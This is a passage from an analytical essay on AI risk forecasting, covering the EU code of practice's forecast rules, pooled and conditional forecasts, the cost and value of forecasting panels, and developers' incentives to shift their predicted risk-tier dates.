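- They must leave a safety margin that allows for models improving after an assessment and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer that has repeatedly expected new capabilities too late should therefore leave more room for error.
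- If they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take measures before continuing. These can include new safeguards or restrictions on the model's release.

The last rule is the most important because it can require a developer to act on a forecast before any test shows that a model is too dangerous. But the code doesn't set a probability at which a future risk counts as reasonably foreseeable. One developer might act at 10% and another at 60%, and both could argue that they followed the code.

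Organizers would also find many permitted answers hard to score. A developer that writes "2027 to 2029" hasn't said whether it sees a 50% or a 95% chance of crossing the tier in those years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the code, could fix this by asking for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates.

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026). In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena argues that this access isn't enough, because AI companies still partly define for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The forecasts have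 the same problem, because each developer chooses the tiers and then predicts when it will reach them.

The signatories considered pooling companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view at a taskforce meeting in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's account of the July meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), doesn't mention the idea.

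All this is good evidence that developers have promised to make forecasts, but it does not show that a forecast has led anyone to delay a release or fund a safeguard. It is also unclear how closely the AI Office can study the estimates. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit.

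### Questions that don't match the decision

A pooled forecast may not give the probability a decision requires. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of crossing a risk tier this year. Averaging the forecasts for each company gives 20%, which is useful to a company planning its own safeguards, but a regulator probably wants to know the chance that at least one company will cross. That chance is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% if the companies' outcomes are independent, and 20% if they will all cross together or not at all. Because the average doesn't determine this probability, the regulator needs to ask forecasters for it directly.

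A forecast may also leave out the effect of the decision. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have underused forecasts. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of losing $20 million and could reduce that chance with a $2 million measure. The measure is worth buying if it lowers the chance to 5%, which saves $3 million on average, but not if it lowers it only to 15%, which saves $1 million. The headline forecast is 20% in both cases, so the company also needs a conditional forecast of the chance of loss if it buys the measure.

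When forecasters make a conditional forecast for each choice a company is considering, the organizer can later score only the forecast for the choice the company made. Conditional forecasts can also be misleading. If companies improve their security mainly when they expect an attack, attacks may be more common among companies with good security, even though the security helps. Forecasters need to know whether to predict what usually accompanies an action or what the action would cause.

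Chris Adams, the other trainee RAND interviewed, found that questions about very unlikely events often had little practical value, and he preferred questions about trends. For example, he would ask how many drones people would register instead of whether there would be a drone strike. A forecast near zero can still matter if a precaution is cheap enough, but a trend question gives more regular feedback. An AI company could ask its panel to forecast the length of the hacking tasks models will be able to complete by December, then decide separately what length would justify new safeguards.

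### Reasons and costs

Decision-makers usually want to know why a forecaster chose a number, partly because the reasons show when to stop trusting it. A manager who knew that a forecast of METR's measure assumed a seven-month doubling time could have rejected the forecast when the May 2026 result came out. A manager with only the median would have had to ask for a new forecast.

RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) argues for fitting forecasts into the structured methods that intelligence analysts already use. RAND had also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with its analysts. This could help forecasts reach the documents that decision-makers read, but it takes more staff time than publishing a probability on a website.

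People may get some of a forecast's value from making it themselves. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) compares asking an AI system for a forecast to having it write an essay, because either way the person misses out on thinking the subject through. He also cites research by Tetlock and colleagues suggesting that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. A planning team might therefore make its own forecasts first, even if it later relies on a more accurate panel or a cheap AI system.

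Human panels are expensive. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts to forecast harmful AI capabilities and other developments. If such a panel answered five or six questions a month, as LEAP does, the grant would come to about $7,400 to $8,900 per question.

Whether that is too much depends on the decision. Suppose the company with the $2 million precaution faces the same choice many times. A good forecaster would give a probability of 25% in 40% of cases and 2% in the rest, and both numbers are accurate. Without forecasts, the company knows only the average probability, 11.2%, so it always buys the precaution. With them, it buys only when the forecast is 25%, and its average cost falls to

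0.4 × $2 million + 0.6 × $0.4 million = $1.04 million.

Each forecast is therefore worth up to $960,000, and its $9,000 price is small by comparison. But if the precaution cost $200,000, the company would buy it whether the forecast was 2% or 25%, so the forecast would be worth nothing. Before paying for a forecast, an organizer should ask the client which answers would change its plan.

### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

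A developer that predicts its next model will reach a higher risk tier may have to pay for safeguards or delay the release. This gives it a reason to predict that the model will reach the tier later. Others have reasons to predict faster progress, such as attracting investors.

Accuracy rewards are usually far too small to remove these incentives. Suppose a developer believes there is a 25% chance that it will cross a tier, and it must take a $2 million precaution if it reports 10% or more. Reporting 9% instead of 25% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.16² = 0.0256 on the 0-to-1 scale. If other people would suffer any loss from skipping the precaution, the penalty for inaccuracy would have to be about $78 million per Brier point to make honesty worthwhile for the developer.

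A stake in the outcome can also affect the measurements behind a forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

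Forecasts can also change the outcome. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, then became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around. A warning can make the predicted event less likely. If a company reports a 70% chance of crossing a tier and slows down in response, the forecast may look wrong even though it was useful. Organizers should therefore record any action that follows a forecast and not treat such a result as an ordinary miss.

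The AI Office could reduce the problem of self-interest by having an independent panel forecast the same tier crossings as the developers. A disagreement would give the office a reason to ask for the evidence behind a developer's date, though it wouldn't prove that the developer was being dishonest, because the panel would know less about unreleased models. After a few years, the office could check whose dates had been closer.
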